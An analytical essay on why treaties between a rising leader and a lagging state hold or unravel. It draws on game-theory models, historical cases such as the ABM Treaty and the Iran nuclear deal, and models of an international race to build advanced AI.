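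They recognise that a state already far ahead has a higher *Q* and may refuse to join. A state that has joined may also break the agreement later if its lead grows. If *Q* is 0.6 at signing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81 and the leader complies. If its lead grows until *Q* is 0.8, breaking is worth 1.08 and the leader does not comply. But if it has also become more worried about a catastrophe, so that *P* rises to 0.2, breaking is worth only 0.96 and it still complies.

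A wider gap between the two states makes the lagging state more willing to comply and the leader less willing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader that shares older discoveries with a lagging state in return for its not racing. In one set of calculations, the lagging state prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more ahead. Both comply only when the gap is exactly two discoveries.

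When the harm from losing the race was set at 1 instead of 4, the leader no longer complied at any gap. These results depend on the numbers chosen. The sharing deal keeps the gap constant, but under a treaty that let it grow, the two states could start inside the workable range and later move outside it while both kept their word.

### How a failure at date 3 undoes date 0

The same test applies to the lagging state. Suppose that holding back lowers its payoff by 0.1 per period and that the promised payment is worth 0.15 more than it would get without the treaty, so the treaty is worth 0.05 per period to it. If it races for one period while the leader still pays, it gains 0.1 but loses 0.05 in every later period, a discounted total of 0.45. It therefore complies as long as it expects the payments to last.

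If the lagging state expects the leader's payments to stop at date 3, however, it loses only the treaty's value at dates 1 and 2 by cheating at date 0. That loss is 0.045 + 0.041, or about 0.086, which is less than the 0.1 it saves by cheating. The lagging state therefore races from the start, even though the leader would have been willing to pay for three periods.

A more generous treaty might pass this check at date 0 and still fail. Assume that the two states choose at the same time in each period and that their only alternatives are the treaty as written and no treaty. The leader will not pay at date 3 or later. At date 2, the lagging state therefore expects no further payments, so it races. At date 1, the leader knows that it will lose 0.33 from this racing whatever it does. The loss no longer deters it, so it takes the 0.15 from not paying. At date 0, the lagging state expects no payments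 from date 1 onward, so it never stops racing.

Game theorists usually illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of 20 towns. In the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, the store has no reason to fight in the last town because there are no later rivals to deter. Fighting in the 19th town therefore won't deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Stafford and Trager find that some deals in which a leader pays its rival money fail for the same reason.

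### What weakens the unravelling

The backward argument works only if both sides know the date of failure and each knows that the other knows it. Governments seldom have this knowledge. Fearon therefore thinks the problem deserves little weight, because cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive when the players are unsure which round is the last.

Suppose instead that retaliation does not fade, but each period brings a 50% chance of a breakthrough that makes the leader immune to it. At date 0, the leader's expected loss from a breach is 0.65, as before, but it now stays at 0.65 until the breakthrough comes, and the leader keeps paying until then.

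The lagging state carries the risk, because it will have held back in the period when the payments stop. With the figures used above, it would accept a 10 per cent chance of this each period but not a 20 per cent chance. Uncertainty about the end therefore helps a treaty only if the end is fairly unlikely to come soon.

Slow change also helps a treaty hold. If retaliation lost a tenth of its force each period instead of half, the leader would first fail the test at date 30. Strict backward reasoning would still start from that date, but it would require both governments to agree on a forecast thirty periods ahead. Stafford and Trager find that some deals in their model of money transfers hold when discoveries are rare, because the lagging state expects the payments to last so long that it will not give them up, even when the leader is one discovery away from ending them.

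A treaty can also last because the lagging state is unsure of the leader's motives. The lagging state may believe that the leader might honour its word even when it would gain by breaking it. An opportunistic leader then has a reason to behave like an honest one, because the lagging state will keep holding back as long as it does. In the worked example, the lagging state will stay in the treaty if it believes there is about a 35 per cent chance that the leader is honest.

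An opportunistic leader that could count on its partner's restraint would do best to break the treaty at date 5 rather than date 3, because retaliation would be even weaker by then. The lagging state would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the leader is opportunistic from two periods of compliance after the test first fails.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a state that might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, an aggressive leader will send any reassuring signal that a restrained one would, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. They add that power may change what officials want, so even a correct judgement of the leader's motives can become outdated.

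### What repetition can secure

Much of the optimism about treaties without a court rests on the folk theorem in game theory. According to this theorem, if the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, their threats can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Those outcomes include a treaty that both sides prefer to racing.

Racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the two states are, because each state's best reply is to race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the states also need a reason to expect it. A signed treaty might provide one by stating what each side should do and what counts as a breach.

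The theorem also assumes that the players face the same game every time, which isn't true when the gap between them is widening. In the extreme case that Patell and Guest model, where the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a promise of restraint holds only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. They doubt that damage to its reputation would normally be a large enough loss, though they expect even a dominant state to lose something from it.

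Patience has another drawback, because a state that cares about the future will also bargain harder over the terms. In Fearon's bargaining model, when each state holds out for the one of two deals it prefers, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate. If both governments halve their discount rates, they can expect to spend twice as long without a treaty.

He also notes that two states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal that neither expects to be enforceable. The treaties that governments sign are therefore likely to be the easier ones to enforce. Good compliance with those treaties would be weaker evidence than it seems that a fast-growing leader would comply with one it has yet to sign.

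The terms may also have to improve for whichever side can break them. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a series of agreements between two parties, only one of which can renege on the current agreement. Every efficient series eventually reaches terms that give this party as much as any efficient, self-enforcing series could. The prospect of better terms later gives it a reason to comply now. If the leader is the party that can renege, the lagging state should not expect to keep its initial share.

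### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

The compliance condition assumes that the lagging state will retaliate after a breach. But retaliation may hurt the lagging state as well, and both governments might prefer to overlook the breach and start again. If the leader expects this, the threat of retaliation will do little to deter it.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets −1. The usual threat is that any cheating will end cooperation for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, carrying out this threat gives each player a discounted total of 0, while returning to cooperation would give each 20, so the victim gains as much as the cheat from calling off the punishment.

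A treaty can use a punishment that the victim would want to carry out. For a set time, the cheat has to cooperate while the victim cheats, and then both return to the original deal. The victim gets 3 during the punishment, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving. With these numbers, one period is long enough, because the cheat gains 1 from its breach and then loses 3, which is worth 2.7 when discounted to the date of the breach.

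The cheat will also accept this penalty. Taking the −1 and then returning to the deal is worth 17 to it. Refusing, which means getting 0 this period and facing the same penalty in the next, is worth only 15.3.

A treaty could copy this by requiring a leader in breach to keep paying, perhaps at a higher rate, while the lagging state suspends some of its own restraint. After a fixed period, both would return to the original terms. The leader would accept the penalty as long as it hurt less than the collapse of the treaty would.

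A well-designed punishment can make retaliation believable, but it can't raise the penalty above what a collapse of the treaty would cost the leader, and that cost shrinks as the gap widens. In the worked example, if the leader breaks the treaty at date 3, the heaviest penalty it would accept at date 4 is about 0.09, because a collapse would cost it no more than that. Discounted to date 3, the penalty is worth 0.08, which is the same as the losses in the table and less than the 0.15 the leader gains by breaking the treaty.

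Forced renegotiation makes the problem worse. Instead of breaching, the leader can announce that it will pay 0.05 from now on and ask the lagging state to agree. If the lagging state does better by accepting than by retaliating, every *ℓ* in the leader's condition is zero, and the treaty fails on the first day regardless of its terms.

Some bargains allow little or no punishment that survives renegotiation. For two firms that compete on price, Farrell and Maskin calculate that full collusion survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the joint profit. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose. This suggests that if a treaty leaves the lagging state very little, the leader may have no credible way to hold that state to the terms.

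Their general proof contained an error. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) corrected it in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, under slightly more demanding conditions. The prisoner's dilemma example does not depend on the faulty step, since the arithmetic above is enough to check it.

### A checklist for the analyst

| Quantity | What to estimate | For which dates |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain from a breach | What it owes minus the least the lagging state would accept, for as long as a response takes | Every date when a payment or other duty falls due |
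| Leader's later losses | Retaliation that the lagging state will still be able to carry out, and will still want to | Every later period until the gap stops widening |
| Weight on the future | The discount factor, and the chance that the present government stays in office | Signing, and each likely change of government |
| Lagging state's gain from racing | The progress it could make before the leader responds | Every date, especially those when the gap is small |
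| Lagging state's stake in the treaty | Payments it can count on, minus the cost of holding back | Signing, and every date until the leader's test first fails |

The analyst should start with the latest date and work back, because a failure at that date changes what both sides can expect at earlier dates. When the gap is widening, the test usually fails first because the leader's later losses are too small to keep it compliant, whereas when the gap is narrowing, the lagging state's gain from racing is more likely to be the cause.

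## How stronger states have behaved in experiments, treaty records and cases

Researchers have used paid bargaining games and records of treaties, alliances and wars to test whether leading states stop keeping their commitments once it is safe to do so, and whether lagging states act first. Two well-documented cases come from the United States, which left agreements with weaker partners. There is fairly good evidence that shifts in power unsettle agreements, but much less that leading states renege whenever they can.

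### Bargaining games played for money

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) had 72 students play Fearon's bargaining model for real money. In each round, two anonymous players divided a prize of one point. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, a lottery gave one of them the whole prize for every remaining round, at a cost of 0.2 points to each. The proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning this lottery in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round onward. The responder was therefore like a state about to fall behind.

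After every round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 70 per cent chance for half the students and a 30 per cent chance for the other half. In the 70 per cent group, fighting in the first round was worth about 2.13 points to the responder, while accepting even the entire prize was worth only 1.56, because the responder would probably reach the later rounds and do badly in them. In the 30 per cent group, fighting was worth 0.8, and an offer of about 0.73 was enough to match it.

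Each student played all eleven others in the session, then played them all again. On the first pass, the two groups rejected first-round offers about equally often. On the second pass, when the players knew the game better, their choices moved closer to the theory's predictions.

| First-round offers, second pass | Rejected in the 70% group | Rejected in the 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
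| At least half the prize | 61% | 45% |
| At least 0.7 of the prize | 61% | 35% |

The difference for all offers is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The generous offers are more informative, because proposers in the 30 per cent group offered only 0.63 on average, and a responder offered less than 0.73 did better by fighting. In the 70 per cent group, responders should have rejected every offer, yet they accepted about two in five of the best ones.

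A longer future led to more fighting in this game, although it helps players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Promising a lagging state a long partnership to reassure it may therefore have the opposite effect, unless something protects its later share.

Tingley also ran the game with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 per cent more likely to reject a first-round offer, but the margin of error ranged from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more, so the lecture may have had no effect.

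Both of Tingley's main groups faced the same shift in power, so his experiment cannot show how much of the fighting the shift caused. Kai Quek's "Rationalist Experiments on War" (2017) comes closer, using laboratory games designed to separate the commitment problem from private information. Quek found that the commitment problem made conflict more common even when neither player had private information.

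The students in Tingley's experiments played anonymously, with no voters, allies or reputation to worry about, and he leaves open whether political leaders would behave the same way. His tests also concern the responder's fear of what will happen later, so they provide little evidence about how a strong government treats a partner that is no longer dangerous.

### Treaties with Native American nations

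Between 1784 and 1911, the United States made hundreds of agreements with Native American nations while its advantage over them grew from modest to overwhelming. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) summarises Spirling's analysis of about 600 of them. He compared their wording by computer, then used historians' knowledge of typical examples to place each one on a scale of how harsh its terms were for the tribe.

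The average U.S. treaty with tribes became harsher in the 1820s. Spirling found little sign that the terms changed because of the 1871 reform, which ended the president's power to negotiate these treaties and gave the House of Representatives a larger say, although historians had paid more attention to that reform. He concludes that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, the weaker side's results hardly depend on which institution negotiates for the stronger.

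This looks much like the gradual extraction in the worked example of a slow shift. American negotiators could get more without breaking an old treaty by proposing a new one that the tribe was less able to refuse. The US population grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 12.9 million in 1830, and after the War of 1812 the tribes around the Great Lakes could no longer count on British support. But population growth also brought more settlers who wanted land. Harsher terms may therefore reflect stronger demand for land as well as greater power, and the treaty texts alone are not enough to separate the two.

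*Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground* (Catalano, 2018) found that treaty drafters often borrowed content and language from earlier documents. Two treaties may therefore look alike because an official reused a draft, so 600 documents contain less independent evidence than they would if each had been written separately.

Another possible explanation for the finding about 1871 is that the terms were already so harsh by then that they could hardly get worse. *Becoming Nations Again* argues that the House was able to end treaty-making partly because the federal government had grown much stronger. If so, the reform was partly a result of the shift in power, which makes it a poor test of whether institutions matter.

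Spirling measures what new treaties demanded, not whether the United States kept the old ones. When Congress ended treaty-making, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. One of these was the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868, which reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men to give up any land. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Congress then made further rations conditional on a sale, and in 1877 it took the hills with signatures from only about a tenth of the men.

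A consent clause like this can give a lagging state a say over later terms, but this one lasted only until the United States had much to gain by ignoring it. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override such treaties by ordinary legislation. In 1980, about a century after the breach, it upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. The Court could rule on the breach only because both parties were under its jurisdiction.

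### Alliances and wars since 1816

Leeds and Savun's *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006) traced what happened to 304 two-member military alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 cases, a member broke a major provision or left before the agreed date. In 75, the members replaced the main obligations with different ones. Another 47 alliances ended as planned, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 either remained in force or gave way to a new alliance with the same obligations.

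The researchers recorded a change in power whenever either member's share of world capabilities, a composite of military and economic measures, had moved by more than 10 per cent since signing. Such a change raised the yearly risk of the alliance ending early by 88 per cent. For example, a yearly risk of 5 per cent would become about 9 per cent, and the chance of an early end within ten years would rise from roughly 40 to 63 per cent. The finding held for thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent.

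This is good evidence that agreements are less stable when power shifts, but it does not show that the stronger side breaks them. The measure treats a member's decline the same as its rise, and it compares each member with the whole world instead of with its partner. The 88 per cent also combines violations with negotiated changes. In *Terminating Alliances*, the published version of the study, Leeds and Savun link changes in power specifically to opportunistic violation. They did not try to identify which member was responsible, because each usually blames the other.

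Forced renegotiation is even harder to identify in these data. Leeds and Savun treat the 75 renegotiations as mutual decisions, though they note that a government with reason to leave an alliance is well placed to persuade its ally to accept new terms. Some of those 75 alliances probably changed because one member could credibly threaten to leave. The count of 105 violations therefore likely understates how often states reneged in the broader sense that includes forced renegotiation.

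The risk of violation was 59 per cent lower in alliances between a major and a minor power than in those between states of similar rank, so a large gap in power did not by itself make alliances unreliable. Leeds and Savun had expected the lower risk because, in their theory, a major power protects a minor one in return for something else it values, so both would lose from a breach. The theory of shifting power also allows for this result, because an unequal relationship can be stable as long as the inequality does not grow.

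Alliances that also covered non-military cooperation, such as trade or the settlement of a border, had a 62 per cent lower risk of violation. Formal ratification made no clear difference, and alliances with more peacetime military coordination were more likely to end in violation, which the researchers could not fully explain. The result on non-military cooperation is the most encouraging for treaty designers, though it may partly reflect that governments write broad agreements with partners they already trust. Findings about allies are also an imperfect guide to treaties between rivals, who have more to gain from each other's weakness.

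A significant change in either ally's political institutions also raised the risk of an early end to the alliance by 53 per cent. The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, whereas the Russian government committed in 1991 to continuing the Soviet Union's agreements.

Statistical studies of preventive war have a different problem. If a state fights to stop a rival from growing, the growth may never happen. A researcher who compares wars with the shifts in power that occurred will then miss the wars that the theory is meant to explain. In "Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War" (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson instead estimated the shifts that governments could have expected. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger.

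Their result supports the prediction about lagging states more directly than the alliance data do. But the result depends on how closely the researchers' forecasts match what governments believed at the time, and a state on course to grow quickly may also alarm its neighbours for other reasons.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. If neither could block a retaliatory strike, neither would be tempted to strike first or need ever more missiles to get past the other's defences. From 1974 each side could keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. By 2001 Russia had taken on the Soviet Union's obligations, and its economy was about 3 per cent the size of the American one at market exchange rates.

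On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the threat of missile attack by terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal was lawful because the treaty let either party leave if it judged its supreme interests to be at risk. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the president needed Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

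Russia had few ways to retaliate that would hurt the United States quickly. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had tied the two treaties together in 2000, so Washington knew this penalty in advance and accepted it. START II had never entered into force anyway. Russia got something in return in May 2002, when Bush signed a binding limit on deployed strategic warheads that his administration had first wanted to keep informal.

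A more serious response came much later, in March 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. If a government values each year at 0.9 times the year before, as in the earlier examples, it gives a harm sixteen years away less than a fifth of its full weight.

The American lead is only one possible explanation for the exit. The threat had changed, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans feel far more exposed. Domestic politics had changed too. Bush had campaigned for missile defences, which many Republicans had wanted since Ronald Reagan's presidency.

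Earlier decisions help to separate these causes. In 2000, Bill Clinton faced an equally weak Russia and a similar threat from North Korea, but he postponed deploying missile defences after failed tests and unsuccessful talks on amending the treaty. Russian weakness was therefore not enough to make the United States leave. Reagan wanted missile defences at least as much as Bush did, and in 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed far more testing than earlier administrations had thought. Yet he stayed in the treaty, even though the Soviet Union was building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that, as Moscow admitted in 1989, violated it.

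Reagan faced a rival that could have built thousands more warheads in response. He also had no working system to deploy, so his restraint is weaker evidence than it first seems. Most plausibly, a new threat and an old Republican ambition gave Washington its motive in 2001, and Russia's weakness meant that Washington risked little by acting on it. In terms of the compliance condition, the gain from leaving the treaty rose and the expected losses fell.

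The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without having a decisive strategic advantage over Russia. Even by the end of 2017, it had only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia still had well over a thousand deployed strategic warheads. Russia, the lagging state, could still destroy the United States, but it could not credibly threaten to do so over a treaty.

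### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that, as a result, Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

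President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iran's nuclear sites, had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. The United States then threatened to shut foreign companies out of its financial system if they kept doing business with Iran. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal and set up a trade channel that avoided the dollar, but it completed only one transaction. Iran's oil exports fell by more than three-quarters within two years.

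Lawyers disagree about whether the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was legal. The US State Department had described the deal as a set of political commitments, which a president could abandon under domestic law without asking Congress. But the UN Security Council had endorsed it in Resolution 2231, and some lawyers argue that this obliged members to carry it out. The United States also skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Iran went to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, and in October 2018 the court ordered the United States to let goods such as food and medicine through to Iran. The United States announced the same day that it was ending that treaty.

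Iran's main way to respond was to expand the nuclear programme it had agreed to limit. It waited a year for the Europeans to compensate it, then exceeded the limits in steps, enriching uranium to 20 per cent and later to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, according to the IAEA. The stockpile gave Iran bargaining power but also made it a target. Israel attacked that month, and the United States joined the attack, bombing three nuclear sites.

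The 2015 Iran nuclear deal treated breaches by the two sides differently. If any of the other parties complained of serious non-performance by Iran, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. The United States tried to use this mechanism in 2020, but most council members replied that the United States had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

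Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States. It could threaten to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop meeting its own obligations, but stopping gave the remaining parties grounds to restore UN sanctions. The US breach therefore led, seven years later, to further penalties for Iran, the lagging state.

This case is weaker evidence about the effects of a widening gap than the ABM Treaty is. The United States was vastly stronger than Iran in 2015 and no less so in 2018. The biggest change in between was a new president. Trump had campaigned on abandoning or replacing the deal, while his opponent, Hillary Clinton, supported it. He objected that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran backed in the region. Even if he was sincere, leaving was also attractive because Iran had already dismantled equipment and shipped out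 uranium, and it could rebuild its programme only slowly and at considerable risk.

### Leaders that keep their agreements

In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. During those 22 years its main rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed, and Panama never had the strength to enforce the agreement. American troops invaded Panama in 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The United States still transferred the canal on the agreed date. This may have been easier because the canal had become less important to the American navy and a second treaty allowed the United States to go on defending the canal's neutrality.

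Strong states also back down when the other side can choose a penalty that hurts politically. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) issued its final ruling against American steel tariffs. The European Union threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, many from states that would matter in the next presidential election, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December.

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, gives a broader explanation for this kind of behaviour in *After Victory* (2001), which studies the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that emerges far ahead could dominate the others, but it would have to keep coercing them. Ikenberry argues that it may do better through strategic restraint, his term for binding itself to institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker states accept its leadership in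 return, and the rules it favours may survive after its advantage has shrunk.

Institutions are supposed to make the leader's restraint credible by giving weaker states regular opportunities to influence its decisions, and by becoming hard to leave as firms, armies and officials on both sides come to depend on them. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this kind of bargain because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their politicians. His strongest example is NATO, which tied American forces to the defence of Europe and gave European governments a say in how the alliance would act.

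Critics doubt that such ties constrain the leader. Randall Schweller, reviewing the book in 2001, argued that institutions constrain weak states far more than strong ones. Later American conduct supports both views. The United States complied with the steel ruling, but from 2017 it blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by the end of 2019 had too few members to hear cases. It has stayed in NATO for more than 75 years, but the alliance still serves American interests, so its survival does not show how much it restrains its strongest member.

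Ikenberry's argument also depends on how the leader expects its lead to change. A leader that expects to be weaker later has reason to lock in favourable rules now. A state that expects to keep pulling ahead has less reason to bind itself, because it could write better rules by waiting. This seems to be the main obstacle to applying lessons from the postwar settlements to a technology whose leader expects rapid growth. Strategic restraint could still appeal to a leader that is uncertain about its future or needs other states' cooperation soon.

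### Signs that a leader is preparing to leave

Neither American exit was sudden. Each followed months or years of public moves that a lagging state could have tracked.

| Sign | Before notice to leave the ABM Treaty, December 2001 | Before exit from the Iran deal, May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators prepare the way | Congress made national missile defence official policy in July 1999 | 47 Republican senators warned Iran in March 2015 that a later president could revoke the deal |
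| A serious candidate opposes the terms | Bush campaigned for broad missile defences in 2000 | Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016 |
| The government calls the terms unacceptable | Bush said in May 2001 that the United States had to move beyond the treaty | Trump refused in October 2017 to certify the deal to Congress |
| The leader demands new terms | American officials pressed Russia during 2001 to amend the treaty or leave it jointly | Trump told European governments in January 2018 to fix the deal or see him leave |
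| A date approaches on which staying in requires a decision | Officials said in July 2001 that planned tests would conflict with the treaty within months | A deadline for renewing sanctions relief fell on 12 May 2018 |

In both cases, the public statements in the third row came about seven months before the decision. Personnel changes can give a later warning. In March and April 2018, Trump replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser, who had both favoured staying in the deal, with two of its opponents. One of the replacements, John Bolton, had been the State Department's senior arms control official when Bush left the ABM Treaty.

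Given the compliance condition, quieter signs are also worth watching for. A leader may look for new suppliers of something it now buys from the lagging state, or protect itself against the form of retaliation the treaty relies on. Such steps reduce what the leader would lose from a later breach, so they weaken its incentive to comply even if its present government took them for innocent reasons.

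A stronger state's demand for new terms can end in renegotiation rather than withdrawal. In 2017 Trump threatened to pull the United States out of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the United States, Canada and Mexico negotiated a replacement that took effect in 2020. A lagging state should therefore decide in advance which terms it would give up to keep the rest.

Most alarms will also be false if exits are rare. Suppose the leader leaves the treaty in one year out of 20, and a certain sign appears in 80 per cent of the years when it leaves and 20 per cent of the years when it stays. After seeing the sign, the lagging state should put the chance of an exit that year at about 17 per cent. That is more than three times the usual risk, but the leader will probably stay. A lagging state that resumed racing at every such sign would usually be the first to break the treaty. It would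 do better to use the warning to prepare a response it can reverse, and to ask for later payments to be brought forward.

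## When restraint serves the leader's own safety

Most of the penalties examined so far depend on what the lagging state can do to a leader that breaks its word, so they shrink as the gap widens. A leader may also hold back because the forbidden technology could escape its control or kill its own people. That danger remains however weak the lagging state becomes.

In the compliance condition, the danger lowers *B(t)*, the value of breaking the treaty. In the treaty that failed at date 3, the leader stood to gain 0.15 from a breach and lose only 0.08 from retaliation. Its share of 0.8 per period was worth 7.2 from the next period on. If the breach had carried a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroyed that 7.2, the leader would have lost another 0.07 in expectation, just enough to keep it in the treaty.

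That breach was a refusal to pay, however, and withholding money adds to the danger from AI only if the lagging state responds by resuming work that could harm the leader too. Fear of the technology therefore gives the leader much more reason to keep to a limit on development than to make promised payments.

### When mutual caution sustains itself

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out how dangerous a race must be before it stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries, such as the United States and China, are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and exactly one gets there first. Each country chooses once whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate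 by spending less effort on reducing risk.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *D*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

*(0.5 − x)G > D*,

where *G* is how much more first place is worth than second. If first place is worth 10, second place 2 and *x* is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 2.4. Above it, neither country gains by accelerating while the other is cautious, so mutual caution sustains itself.

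In this model, racing can also persist however large *D* is, because neither country gains by stopping alone. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers *D* whatever it does, and caution only lowers its chance of coming first. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each side wants to do what it expects the other to do.

In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries earn returns on less advanced AI. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, whether caution lasts depends largely on those returns. As AGI seems closer, it depends more on how the danger compares with the prize. A treaty could therefore hold for years for commercial reasons, then near the end hold only if the countries fear the danger enough to forgo the prize.

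The RAND model has no leader, since both countries have the same chance when they move at the same pace. Predicting what a leader would do requires a model in which one country starts ahead.

### A leader that can pause and still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses to make its system safe. The paper assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe depends only on whether the winner raced or paused.

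The formulas simplify if the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot (*W* = 1 and an uncertainty setting of 0.1). A state will pause alongside its rival if *C* is at least 5.2*v* − 1, where *v* is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. If *C* is at least 19.7*v* − 1, it will pause even if its rival races.

When the two states are level, each has an even chance of winning (*v* = 0.5). Each will join a mutual pause if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and will pause alone if it is at least about nine times as bad. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause however mild the catastrophe would be, and will pause alone if the catastrophe is at least about as bad as winning is good. The lagging state will join only if a catastrophe is more than 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those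 two thresholds, the leader pauses while the lagging state races to overtake it.

A wider gap thus makes the leader more willing to hold back, contrary to the findings of Aarne and Petrie and of Stafford and Trager. This is because a pause in this model slows a state without taking it out of the race. A leader that would win 90 per cent of the time at equal effort still wins about 67 per cent of the time if it pauses and its rival does not. The model fits careful development better than a treaty that forbids the technology.

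The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper bases the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledges considerable uncertainty about it.

### A leader that waits to be caught

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival profit-seeking firms that can change their pace at any moment, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety line, which represents the highest capability researchers can handle safely, rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm crosses that line, a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the less capable firm adds no danger.

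Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. Suppose also that the safety line rises half as fast as capability can, and that the yearly risk is the same however far past the line a firm goes. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by about 10 per cent a year. If both keep to the line instead, each gives up half of that growth, so mutual restraint is worth it when the risk exceeds about 5 per cent a year.

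If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up half of its own 20 per cent and the rival's growth does not slow. Racing against a rival that will never slow down is therefore the better choice unless the risk exceeds about 10 per cent. When the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, both restraint and racing are equilibria.

In general, the two cutoffs are *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, where *α* is the growth in profit from a firm's own development, *β* is the harm from its rival's development, and *g* is the speed of the safety line as a fraction of full speed. The cutoffs are further apart when the rivals can do each other more harm.

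In this model, a leader that holds back loses its lead. It stays on the safety line while its rival races to catch up, and then both advance with the line. In one of the researchers' examples, a leader expects 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from slowing down if its rival will keep racing after drawing level, so it slows down only if it expects the rival to stop racing too.

The formulas also imply that a wide gap makes restraint harder. With the growth figures above and a discount rate of 15 per cent, a leader on the line facing a yearly risk of 6 per cent will wait only if its lead is less than about a year of full-speed development. If the risk is 8 per cent, it will wait even with a lead of nearly four years, and if the risk is above 10 per cent, it will wait whatever its lead.

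### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

The May and September models give different results for a widening gap because they differ in how much the leader loses by holding back. Roussel and colleagues assume that a leader who pauses still wins, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that it waits until its rival catches up. A treaty that froze both states in place would fall between these cases, since the leader would keep its lead but could not use it to win.

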